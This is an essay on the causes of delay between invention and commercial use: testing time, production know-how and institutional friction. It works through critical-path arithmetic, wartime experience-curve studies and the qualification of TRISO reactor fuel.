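# Physics, learning and institutions as causes of delay between invention and commercial use

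## Three causes of delay and how to tell them apart

Commercialization delay is the time between a working laboratory version of a technology and its routine production and sale. It often lasts decades. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traced thirteen technologies, from the car to the LED light, and found a median of 18 years between the first laboratory prototype and the first commercial product. The compact fluorescent bulb and the flat-screen LCD television took 5 years, while grid-connected solar power took 37. Widespread use, defined as a fifth of a technology's peak numbers, came a median of 32 years after the prototype. The International Energy Agency put the time from first prototype to commercialization at about three decades for solar panels and electric-car batteries, as Axios' *The long road to clean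 energy innovation* (2020) reported.

These figures depend a good deal on which dates are used for invention and commercial use, and there is no agreed rule for choosing either. Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954 and had a module powering telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Counting that as commercial use gives a delay of one year. Gross and colleagues instead counted commercial use from the first commercial solar units on the German grid, which gives 37 years. They also picked only technologies that succeeded, so their medians leave out those that had not reached commercial use.

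Explanations of the delay fall into three groups, all of which can be seen in building a house. Testing time is the time that physical processes, trials and qualification tests take, however much money or skill is available. A builder who pours a concrete floor, for example, has to wait for it to cure. Production know-how is the skill and process knowledge that a firm or industry gains by making the thing. The builder's first tiled bathroom takes him far longer than his twentieth, and a book on tiling would have helped only a little. Institutional friction is delay from financing, markets, permits, regulation and organisation, such as the two months he waits for planning permission. It includes missing complementary investment, which is spending on infrastructure, layout, skills or organisation without which a new technology yields little. Electric cars, for example, need charging points.

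Several American agencies already score these things separately. Technology readiness levels rate maturity on a nine-step scale. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* traces the scale to one that the researcher Stan Sadin conceived in 1974. Level 1 is an observed basic principle, level 4 is a rough assembly that works in a laboratory, and level 9 is a system with a record of successful operation.

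Commercialization delay therefore starts at about level 4 and can run well past level 9, because a device may work in the field before any factory can produce it routinely. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* cover that gap with a separate scale, whose upper levels can't be reached by study alone. At level 9 on this scale, the maker has already produced the item at a low rate and analysed learning curves with actual data. The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels* add 17 risks of another kind, including regulation, supply chains and a shortage of workers. For military projects, MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025) puts such scales side by side, scoring separately whether a technology works, whether anyone can produce it at the required cost and whether buyers have accepted it.

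A readiness level indicates a technology's stage of development, though, without showing how long the next stage will take. The Department of Defense warns that its numbers only rank the stages in order, so a single step may take one year or ten. One of NASA's success stories is the chevron, a saw-toothed edge on a jet nozzle that reduces noise. It went from basic concept to commercial airliners in about seven years, a rise that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

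### The critical path

A project takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Kelley and Walker based a planning method for the chemical firm du Pont on this fact and called the chain the critical path (*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, 1959). A step can start only when every step it depends on has ended, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times.

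An imaginary new battery takes 2 years to design. Testing (4 years) and permitting (5 years) then run at the same time. Once both are finished, the plant takes 3 years to build. Ramp-up, when the staff learn to run the plant at its full rate, takes another 3. Testing ends in year 6 and permitting in year 7, so construction starts in year 7 and routine production starts in year 13.

| What disappears | Years to routine production | Years saved |
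|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 0 |
| Permitting | 12 | 1 |
| Testing | 13 | 0 |
| Permitting and testing | 8 | 5 |

Removing testing alone saves no time, because testing has a year of slack, which Kelley and Walker called float. Removing permitting saves only one year, because construction then has to wait for testing.

Regulation accounts for one of the 13 years of delay if the tests stay as they are, but five if the tests have already been removed. Both figures are correct, so a claim about the share of delay due to regulation means little unless we know what else is being held fixed.

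The causes' shares of the delay also don't add up to 100%. Removing each of the five steps on its own saves 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 years, a total of 9 years or 69% of the delay. Adding up the full length of every step gives 17 years, or 131%. Averaging over the order of removal makes the shares add up to 100% and credits permitting with 3 of the 5 joint years and testing with 2. But this is a bookkeeping convention, and it is of little help to a minister who can change only the permits.

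Institutions may also determine the order of the steps. If the regulator won't start its review until the tests are over, permitting follows testing and the battery takes 17 years. In that case, removing testing saves 4 years, removing permitting saves 5, and removing both saves 9, so the delays from these two causes add up. But a rule that let testing and permitting overlap would also save 4 years, without removing any test or permit.

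Durations are also uncertain, so steps with slack matter more than they appear to on a chart with fixed durations. Suppose testing is equally likely to take 2 or 6 years. Its average is still 4 years, but the average project now takes 13.5 years, because a long test delays construction and a short one saves no time. Kelley and Walker objected for this reason to a parallel US Navy method, which computed dates that were too early because it used average durations in the chart.

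### The speed-up cap

Often a step gets faster without disappearing. Let p be the share of the critical path that gets faster, and s the factor by which it does. If the old duration is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the rest shrinks to p/s, so the whole project goes faster by

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.4 and a tenfold acceleration, S is 1.56. As s grows without limit, S approaches the speed-up cap of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Finishing a project ten times sooner requires accelerating at least 90% of its critical path.

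Computer designers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies it to research and engineering. He supposes that artificial intelligence could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, which would limit the overall speedup to a factor of about 1.4. Much of the rest is prototypes, physical tests, certification and new production lines. For pure mathematics he supposes 90%, which gives a limit of 10. The percentages are his guesses, offered for illustration, so the limits are equally uncertain.

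The formula can overestimate the speedup because it treats the critical path as fixed. Permitting fills 5 of the battery's 13 critical years, so p is 0.38 and, by the formula, instant permits would make the project 1.63 times as fast. The true figure is 13/12, or 1.08, because testing replaces permitting on the critical path. The formula can also underestimate the speedup. Duraisamy grants that his kinds of bottleneck are not independent and that their proportions could change once capability crosses some threshold. For instance, a better design might need fewer tests, in which case faster thinking would shorten a step that had looked purely physical. Much of the disagreement over how far a very capable artificial intelligence could cut commercialization delay is about whether p would stay constant.

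### What it costs to hurry

Spending more can shorten a job, but only up to a point. Kelley and Walker gave every job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible at any cost. Between the two, cost rises as the duration falls, first because the manager pays for extra labour and then because workers on a crowded site get in each other's way.

The cost of shortening a whole project grows faster than the time saved. A sensible manager first speeds up the critical job that is cheapest to hurry. As the path gets shorter, other chains of jobs become critical too, and the manager has to pay to hurry several jobs at once. Testing belongs among the steps whose crash duration equals their normal duration. That duration is fixed only for a given method, however. Kelley mentioned that a builder can choose ordinary or quick-setting concrete, with nothing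 in between, so someone who cannot hurry the curing may still be able to change the material.

The first months cut from a schedule can cost surprisingly little. In du Pont's first trial of the method, on the plan for a $10 million chemical plant, the computed schedule saved two months at no extra cost and two more for a 1% rise in variable direct cost. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical, so only those needed hurrying, whereas a manager without the chart would probably have rushed everything. Du Pont did not run the site by the new schedule, so these gains were only on paper, and Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the two free months may have been padding in the old estimate. Better evidence came from du Pont's Louisville works, where the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better planning.

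### How the causes feed each other

A delay from one cause tends to lengthen the delays from the others, although we have so far treated the length of each step as independent. Long tests, for example, make a project more expensive to finance. An investor who wants 10% a year must get back $2.14 for each dollar after 8 years and $3.45 after 13. If the uncertainty of the tests leads her to ask for 20%, those amounts rise to $4.30 and $10.70. Projects that would have been profitable after a short wait become unprofitable, and to an outsider the problem looks like a shortage of finance.

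Scarce capital in turn delays the production from which firms learn. A firm in the valley of death, the financing gap between venture money for prototypes and cheap capital for proven plants, makes little and so learns little. Because it has not started down the experience curve (the observed fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows), its costs stay high, which keeps lenders away.

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* presents large nuclear reactors as the worst case of the loop. A prototype costs billions, which a developer can hardly justify as research unless the machine also sells power. The first-of-a-kind plant, the first to use the technology at commercial scale, is therefore also the first real test. When a part does not fit, the builders stop work while they solve the problem and possibly go back to the regulator for approval. A gap in production know-how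 then leads to a permitting delay and a larger interest bill, and one could fairly attribute the lost months to any of the three causes.

### Ways of separating them

A natural experiment is a historical event that changed one cause of delay for reasons unrelated to the others. Gross and colleagues report a possible example. Combined-cycle gas turbines, which use their own exhaust heat to raise steam and generate more power, took just 5 years to reach widespread use in Britain after a 15-year moratorium on gas generation. The moratorium may not explain the whole wait, because Britain privatised its electricity industry at about the time the moratorium ended, and engineers abroad had kept improving the turbines while it was in force. Events that change only one cause are rare, and even a perfect one shows only how much time is saved when the other causes stay as they were. In the battery example,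 an event that abolished permits would show a saving of 1 year, but not that abolishing them would save 5 years if the tests were already gone.

Comparisons between countries are easier to find. If two countries build the same machine and one takes twice as long, physics is unlikely to be the reason. But countries also differ in wages, suppliers, finance and law, and those that start later can learn from those that started earlier. Gross and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over fast energy transitions. Energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool cited nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China as examples. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that the fast cases generally involved substitutes for an older technology, products already used in other markets, or products with large and obvious benefits for adopters.

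Engineers can also break a product's cost into items and ask what changed each one: cheaper material, a larger plant, fewer hours of labour, a lower interest rate. This is the most detailed of the three methods, but it measures money, and a cheap step can delay an expensive project. The jobs in du Pont's chemical plant ranged from $50 to $50,000, and a cost breakdown gives the small ones almost no weight even when they are on the critical path. It also identifies only the immediate cause. It can show that a larger plant lowered the cost per unit, but not whether the firm could build that plant because it had learned how or because a bank had finally agreed to lend.

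Since each method fails in a different way, the most useful evidence comes from episodes in which one cause changed a great deal and the others much less. Nine cases fit reasonably well. In American war production and the Covid-19 vaccine programmes, governments supplied money and demand on a scale no market would have. Cellulosic ethanol also had funding and a guaranteed market, so it is a useful check on those two. The qualification of coated-particle reactor fuel isolates the effect of a test's length. With AI-designed drugs, the design stage is faster but human trials still take years. The institutions around a reactor differ between countries, whose nuclear build times can be compared, and they also changed in the US reactor pilot programme of 2025 and 2026. Enhanced geothermal power provides evidence about financing first plants, and electric motors about rebuilding factories around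 a machine that already worked.

Five of the nine concern energy, which probably skews the group towards long delays. Gross and colleagues found that the median time from invention to widespread use was 43 years for electricity generation and 27 years for consumer and other end-use products. An average over the nine would therefore be a poor guide to technology in general.

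## American war production and the question whether output itself lowers cost

A firm or a government can shorten commercialization delay by building faster if production itself lowers cost. If costs fall for other reasons, building faster mostly means buying more units while they are still expensive.

The usual evidence that production lowers cost is the experience curve. Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production, published one for aircraft in 1936. He noticed that each aeroplane needed less labour, material and overhead as the total number built went up. In the standard form of the curve, the cost of the xth unit is

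C(x) = C1·x^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply cost declines. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of about 20%, which means a b of about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. The doublings get harder to come by, however. The first takes one extra aircraft and the tenth takes 512.

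Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting* that engineers came to treat the "20 percent learning curve" as a rule of thumb. Researchers have since found similar curves for machine tools, chemicals, semiconductors and ships. Governments often justify subsidies for a young industry on this basis, paying for the expensive early units in the hope that later ones will be cheap enough to sell without help.

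### Why a falling curve may mislead

Cheaper goods sell more, so a fall in cost can cause a rise in output as well as result from one. Suppose producers learn nothing from experience, but better materials lower the cost of one product by 2% a year and of another by 10%. Sales of each would grow by 4% a year at a constant price, and each 1% off the price adds another 1%. If prices fall as fast as costs, sales of the first product grow by 6% a year and sales of the second by 14%. The product whose output grows faster also gets cheaper faster, which is the same pattern that learning would produce.

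Ordinary production records have a further problem, which Nordhaus (2009) set out in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. Suppose cost falls partly through learning, with exponent b, and partly through outside progress at a steady rate h. Outside progress is everything that doesn't depend on the product's own cumulative output, such as research or ideas from other industries. If output has been growing at a steady rate g, cumulative output grows at g too, and cost falls at the rate

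h + bg

An analyst can get g and the total rate of decline from the records, but many pairs of h and b give the same total. Suppose output grows at 0.30 a year and cost falls at 0.10 a year. Three interpretations fit these figures equally well, but they imply different rates of cost decline if growth tripled to 0.90.

| Reading | b | h | Learning rate | Years to a tenfold cost fall, growth unchanged | Years to a tenfold cost fall, growth tripled |
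|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All learning | 1/3 | 0 | 21% | 23 | 8 |
| Half learning | 1/6 | 0.05 | 11% | 23 | 12 |
| No learning | 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 23 | 23 |

The time a tenfold fall in cost takes is 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, divided by the yearly rate of decline. With tripled growth, cost falls at 0.30, 0.20 or 0.10 a year, so a tenfold fall takes about 8, 12 or 23 years. The table leaves out a lag of about a year while cumulative output catches up with the faster growth. If people try to speed up learning by building faster, the time they must wait therefore differs by up to 15 years depending on which side of the dispute is right.

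Building faster also requires buyers for the extra output. If the whole decline is due to learning, a tenfold fall in cost needs a thousandfold rise in cumulative output, whether that takes 8 years or 23. If half of it is due to learning, tripling the growth rate brings the tenfold fall in 12 years, but cumulative output must then rise about thirty-thousandfold, which few markets could absorb. The limits are how fast firms can expand and how much buyers want. The speed-up cap does not apply here, because learning and outside progress lower cost at the same time, whereas steps on a critical path follow one another.

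Fluctuations in output in principle help an analyst tell the two causes apart, but cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out most of them. In American military aircraft contracts during the boom of 1942 and 1943, for example, monthly growth in cumulative output varied only about a seventh as much as monthly growth in output itself (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*).

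Analysts who leave out h credit the whole decline in cost to learning, which usually exaggerates learning's effect. In one of Nordhaus's examples, outside progress lowers cost by 1% a year and learning has no effect. Output grows by 5% a year, 4% from rising demand and 1% because the price falls. Dividing the 1% fall in cost by the 5% growth in output gives an apparent b of 0.2, or a learning rate of 13%, when the true b is zero. If the true b is 0.25, the same method gives an estimate of 0.4.

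Nordhaus also fitted experience curves to 34 American industries, using up to sixty years of data. With h left out, only 4 of them had a b in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. When he estimated h as well, the new estimates of b were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.009). Industries such as farming and retail differ greatly from one factory making one model, so this is better evidence against the statistical method than against learning in factories. This flaw in the method still matters for policy, because energy models use such estimates to choose between technologies. With an assumed b of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, a model that counts outside progress as learning would understate the cost of an extra unit by 39% to 51%.

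### What the war changed

The Second World War weakened the link from low cost to high sales. In 1940 price was one of 12 criteria for placing American military contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated the effort, had only three criteria: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The services probably made some substitutions, since they could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft, but they could not buy boots instead of bombers just because boots had become cheaper.

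Monthly output also rose and then fell, so it did not always increase with experience and time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling after the cutback, which is evidence against high monthly output as the main reason for the improvement. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of time, which would require data on many products with different histories.

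Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, mostly aircraft. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, taken from a once-secret handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indexes for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. In each set they estimated how far cost fell as cumulative output grew, and how far it fell each month regardless of output. This time trend corresponds to Nordhaus's h.

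| Records | Learning rate, allowing for the time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is close to the middle reading in the example above, in which tripling the growth of output roughly halves the wait.

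In the labour records, cumulative output grew at 20.1% a month, b was 0.217 and the time trend was 2.2% a month. Hours per unit therefore fell at 2.2 + 0.217 × 20.1, or about 6.6% a month, which halved them every ten or eleven months. If cumulative output had grown half as fast, with b and the trend unchanged, halving would have taken about 16 months.

Unit costs and contract prices fell much more slowly than labour hours, at 0.8% a month. Part of the gap arises because aircraft, which improved unusually fast, dominate the labour records. Factories may also have replaced labour with machinery, which reduces hours by more than it reduces cost. The cost records are therefore a better guide to how soon a product becomes affordable, and the learning rates calculated from them are well below Wright's 20%.

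The contract-price results are also weaker statistically. The effect of experience is no longer statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend, although the margin of error is wide. Lafond and colleagues left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other familiar goods, because its prices rose. Government negotiators often used Wright's curve when they bargained with aircraft makers, so some of the fall in contract prices may reflect the savings they expected from the curve. The time trend's share also depends on estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war, and it rises to as much as 70% under other plausible assumptions.

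The time trend covers whatever improved all the products together, which in a war may include effects of the war effort itself. For example, managers could have carried methods from one munitions plant to another, and a larger programme might then have sped up the trend as well. Lafond and colleagues looked for such an effect by adding total war output to their equations, but found no consistent effect.

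### Liberty ships and new equipment

Shipyards and factories bought equipment while they were gaining experience, so savings from a new crane can look like the result of practice on an experience curve. The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, was long a textbook case of learning. American yards built nearly 2,500 of them in three years, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to learning.

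Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records of investment and ship quality from the National Archives. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the new capital figures, and part of the yards' productivity gain came from lowering quality. Lafond and colleagues read his result as showing that most of the improvement came from extra capital. They also cite a study of new factories by Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort, in which accounting for the age of the equipment removed or reversed the effect of calendar time. Some of the time trend in the war records may therefore also reflect new machinery.

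The difference between machines and practice matters for commercialization delay because a yard can borrow money to install cranes before it builds its first ship, but its welders can get practice only by welding. To the extent that Thompson is right, the apparent shortage of production know-how was partly a shortage of capital. The two are hard to separate completely, because a yard may need to build some ships before it knows which cranes to buy.

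### Aircraft plants under pressure

Reverse causation is still possible at the level of a single plant. The armed forces needed bombers whatever they cost, but they could choose who built them, and a plant that was already doing well was an obvious choice. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using shifts in demand that came from changes in military strategy and were unrelated to any one plant's performance.

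Ilzetzki (2023), the discussion paper that preceded the article, uses records covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Production lines with more accumulated experience had already been more productive the year before, as one would expect if orders went to the better plants. Ilzetzki therefore divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and used the output of all other lines making the same type as a proxy for the demand facing each line. Even mediocre bomber plants got more orders when the air force wanted more bombers.

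Each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar after allowing for floor space and weekly operating hours, so bigger buildings and longer shifts probably don't fully explain it. In plants that had been running closest to capacity early in the war, output per hour rose about 60% more than in other plants, and output for a given amount of labour and capital rose about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. When a plant is already busy, getting more output from longer hours is expensive, so managers have more reason to look for a better method.

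Much of what the plants learned was already known elsewhere. Before 1940 they built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications, although car makers had used assembly lines for decades. Aircraft managers had insisted that assembly-line methods would not work for something as complex as an airframe, and the methods were also too expensive for small peacetime orders. Large wartime orders made them worthwhile. Plants brought in managers from the car industry, sent work out to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Low demand had kept firms from using available know-how until the war, and the gains from finally using it would show up in an experience curve as learning.

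The studies disagree about whether past or current output caused the improvement. Lafond and colleagues found that current monthly output had almost no effect once they allowed for experience and time. Ilzetzki, by contrast, found that the effect of cumulative output faded quickly once he allowed for current output, though he warns that the two are very hard to separate. Evidence from individual products is also mixed. Ford's armoured car kept improving after output dropped, but Kazuhiro Mishina's study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled back.

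How a government would try to lower a product's cost depends on whether experience or pressure matters most. If experience matters most, the benefit of a large early order should last after the order is filled. If pressure matters most, spreading the same money thinly over half-idle plants may bring little improvement. Ilzetzki's estimates can't show how a slack plant would respond, because even his less busy plants were working harder than was normal in peacetime.

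### Where the know-how resided

A firm that stops production may lose what it has learned, depending on whether the know-how is in its workers, its equipment or its routines. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson tracked productivity and defects in a car plant and, according to Lafond and colleagues, documented in detail how knowledge passed from one shift to another. When know-how spreads this way, a plant can probably keep some of it after the workers who first acquired it leave.

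Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the labour hours for every one. The first 112 follow a normal experience curve with a learning rate of 30%, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours rose. Neither a strike in 1977 nor the costs of changing the production rate explained the rise.

Benkard's explanation is forgetting. Instead of counting every aircraft ever built, he let the stock of experience shrink each month:

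E(t) = 0.96·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where E is experience and q is the number of aircraft finished in a month. The 0.96 is his estimate, and it implies that only 61% of the experience held at the start of a year is left at the end. With steady output, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of production. A plant that finishes three aircraft a month never has the experience of more than 75, however many it has built. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so it repeatedly lost experience and had to rebuild it.

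Most of the know-how was in the workforce, and the union contract may have made the losses worse. Senior workers had the right to move into better jobs as they opened and to displace junior workers during layoffs. A single opening could put new people in as many as ten positions.

Forgetting can be hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard notes that the same records might fit either a 20% learning rate or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. Earlier research had also found forgetting in wartime shipyards, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used fuller records and found much less, possibly none. The yards built nearly identical ships without interruption, which may be why they forgot less than Lockheed did. If so, an industry that depends on occasional orders could spend much of its time relearning.

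Know-how can also leak to competitors. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) covers seven generations of computer memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output may be faulty. Engineers use each production run to adjust the process, and the faulty share can eventually fall below 10%. The average learning rate was about 20%. These figures need more caution than wartime ones because they come from a commercial market, where cheaper chips sell more.

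A firm learned three times as much from an extra chip of its own as from an extra chip made by another firm. Even so, a firm with a tenth of world production would get about three-quarters of its learning from other firms' chips. Learning passed between countries as easily as within them, so a government that subsidises its own chip makers also helps their foreign competitors. This makes the subsidy less attractive to the country paying for it, but helps the technology to spread.

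### Whether the results carry over to new technologies

American factories mostly mass-produced designs that already worked. The B-17's design was essentially settled after Boeing's Seattle plant had built 134 of the 6,981 it would eventually make. Later changes were small, and separate modification centres fitted much of the equipment that kept changing. Production suffered when designs did change, and Ford blamed design changes for part of its delay in reaching full output of B-24 bombers at Willow Run. The wartime evidence therefore applies best to the last part of the delay between invention and commercial use, after engineers have settled on a design.

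A new technology usually goes through several designs, and production experience carries over only partly from one to the next. Benkard estimated that a version of the TriStar with a shorter fuselage shared only about 70% of its production tasks with earlier versions, although Lockheed built them in the same plants. For memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found carry-over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak in both. A developer who redesigns the product after every few units may never gain enough experience with any one design to lower its cost much.

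Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found substantial technical progress in products that nobody was yet making commercially, so some improvement also comes before there is any commercial production to learn from. Even after production starts, research may cause much of the fall in cost. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen studied a large chemical firm and found that experience and falling cost were most closely linked in products whose production process the firm had researched. A firm gains more from such research when it makes more of the product, so extra demand could still be the cause. But a government might then get some of the same benefit by paying for the research directly. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for individual products, so their estimate of the effect of experience may include some of the effect of research.

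How much costs fall with experience varies widely between products. Some hardly get cheaper, and in nuclear construction costs have sometimes risen. One proposed reason for the variation is complexity. When the parts of a design depend closely on one another, an engineer who improves one has to change several others, and fewer attempts succeed.

Wartime conditions may also have held learning back. Most aircraft makers worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs and added a fixed fee, which gave them little direct reason to economise, though good performance could bring more orders. A firm that keeps its savings has a stronger motive to find them, so learning rates could be higher in a commercial market than they were in wartime.

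Lafond and colleagues advise governments to check whether a product has become cheaper with experience before paying to stimulate its output. That advice is hard to follow for a technology that nobody has produced yet. Its backers have to use a similar product's learning rate, and choosing 10% instead of 20% raises the expected cost after ten doublings of cumulative output from 11% of the first unit's cost to 35%.

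## Qualifying coated-particle reactor fuel and the length of a test

Money and large orders can speed up learning in a factory, but they do little to speed up a test that depends on a slow physical process. Nuclear fuel, for example, has to spend years in a reactor before anyone knows how well it lasts.

TRISO (tristructural isotropic) fuel consists of particles slightly less than a millimetre across. Each has a uranium kernel surrounded by a porous carbon buffer, a layer of dense carbon, a layer of silicon carbide and a second layer of dense carbon. Manufacturers press thousands of particles into a graphite cylinder called a compact, about 25 mm long. The coatings provide much of the containment that a building provides in an ordinary reactor, so the safety case depends on very few of them failing. Qualifying the fuel means showing that particles made to a given specification behave as assumed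 in the safety case.

Germany had made and tested excellent TRISO fuel by the 1980s, but American fuel performed much worse. *DOE Advanced Gas Reactor Fuel Development and Qualification Program* (Demkowicz, 2023) describes a batch from the early 1990s that was the best the United States had yet made. The designers' models predicted no failures, but about 700 of the 230,000 particles failed. The Department of Energy started the Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme in 2002 to close the gap with Germany, according to the programme's technical director (Demkowicz, 2024, *DOE Advanced Gas Reactor Fuel Development and Qualification Program Overview*).

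### Four irradiations and an approval

The programme's engineers copied the German coatings as closely as they could from published information. They chose a different kernel, a mixture of uranium oxide and uranium carbide, because it tolerates longer use. They made the first fuel in a small laboratory coater and moved to larger equipment in stages.

The fuel then went into the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho in four campaigns. The table's data come from Idaho National Laboratory's *Technical Program Plan for INL Advanced Reactor Technologies Advanced Gas Reactor Fuel* (2018) and, for the last campaign, from Pham, Palmer and colleagues (2021), *AGR 5/6/7 Irradiation Test Final As-Run Report*. A full-power day is the exposure from one day at full power, so two days at half power count as one.

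| Campaign | Purpose | In the reactor | Calendar days | Full-power days | Particles | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGR-1 | First laboratory-scale fuel | Dec 2006 – Nov 2009 | 1,047 | 620 | 300,000 | 0 |
| AGR-2 | Particles from a larger coater | Jun 2010 – Oct 2013 | 1,211 | 559 | 114,000 | 4 at most |
| AGR-3/4 | Leakage from particles designed to fail | Dec 2011 – Apr 2014 | 845 | 369 | – | Intended |
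| AGR-5/6/7 | Final qualification and safety margin | Feb 2018 – Jul 2020 | 887 | 361 | 570,000 | Hundreds, nearly all in one capsule |

AGR-5/6/7 had five capsules. No particles failed in Capsules 4 and 5, and perhaps four failed in Capsule 2. About 15 failed in Capsule 3, which the engineers deliberately ran above normal temperatures. Capsule 1 held 54% of the particles, and a few hundred of them had failed by the end of the sixth of nine reactor cycles. After that, a faulty gas line made counting impossible.

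The experiment itself seems to have caused much of the damage in Capsule 1. Nickel from failing temperature probes contributed by attacking the silicon carbide. Stempien, Palmer and Pham (2022), in *Initial Observations from Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR)-5/6/7 Capsule 1*, also describe a design error that left the graphite holder loose in its shell, and temperatures higher than predicted. The failures are therefore weak evidence against the fuel, but they spoiled more than half of the final test.

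After irradiation, the laboratories imitated an accident by holding some compacts from AGR-1 and AGR-2 at 1,600, 1,700 or 1,800°C for about 300 hours. In the reactors this fuel is meant for, a loss of cooling would bring the hottest fuel to about 1,600°C for some tens of hours. Demkowicz reports that no particle lost all its coatings at 1,600 or 1,700°C. At 1,600°C, the silicon carbide layer alone failed in roughly one particle in 15,000, which lets caesium escape.

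Heating tests on fuel from the final campaign have given similar results so far. *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts* reports no sign of coating failure in three compacts after about 300 hours at 1,600°C. *Preliminary results from post irradiation heating tests* describes one apparent silicon carbide failure, in a compact that had run at 1,361°C in the reactor.

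The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, submitted the AGR-1 and AGR-2 results to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 31 May 2019. The NRC's final approval, reprinted in EPRI's *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2020), is dated 11 August 2020, three weeks after AGR-5/6/7 left the reactor. The approval did not rely on results from that campaign.

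NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* lets any manufacturer use the measured failure rates if its particles fall within the tested ranges, regardless of how it makes them. The approval covers only the particles, so a reactor developer must still qualify the finished compact or pebble. Developers must also justify any use of the heating results above about 1,600°C. The approval excludes short-lived fission products other than gases because they decay before anyone can open the capsules and measure them.

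### Where the years went

The NRC approved the fuel 17.3 years after fuel-making began in May 2003. The approved fuel spent the equivalent of 3.2 of those years at full power.

| Phase | Years |
|---|---|
| Making the first fuel and building the first test | 3.7 |
| AGR-1 and AGR-2 at full power | 3.2 |
| Reactor shut down or below full power during those campaigns | 3.0 |
| Gap between AGR-1 and AGR-2 | 0.6 |
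| Cooling, examination and writing up after AGR-2 | 5.6 |
| The regulator's review | 1.2 |

Idaho National Laboratory notes that making the fuel was on the critical path at first, and that examining the irradiated fuel was on it later. Examining AGR-1 took six and a half years, although much of that overlapped with AGR-2's time in the reactor. The 17 heating tests on AGR-1 fuel would have taken about seven months if run back to back in a single furnace. The staff also had to dismantle the capsules, measure what had leaked out and search for rare failed particles among thousands of good ones.

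More staff and equipment can shorten this kind of work. For AGR-5/6/7, planners divided the examination between two laboratories to finish sooner, at a higher cost. But Demkowicz reported in July 2024 that analysis of AGR-3/4 was still going on, ten years after its irradiation ended.

The longest interruption came before the final campaign, when the reactor held none of the programme's fuel for almost four years. The original kernels met the specification but had small cracks. Engineers thought the cracks would produce misshapen particles during coating, so in February 2014 the programme decided to make new kernels. The manufacturer, BWXT, had to hire and train operators and repair equipment that had stood idle, much as Lockheed had to rebuild its experience when airliner orders recovered. The finished compacts were not ready until March 2017, and the irradiation began eleven months later.

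Delays in the reactor's schedule also cut the AGR-5/6/7 fuel test from 13 planned cycles to nine, so the fuel was irradiated for 361 full-power days instead of 500.

Lack of money and customers also slowed the programme, but the delay is hard to measure in months because the laboratory revised its plan each year to fit its funding. The government halted design of a demonstration reactor in 2011, partly because it had no private partner. In 2013 work on the mechanical properties of the coatings stopped for lack of funds. Since no reactor needed the fuel yet, finishing early would have brought little benefit.

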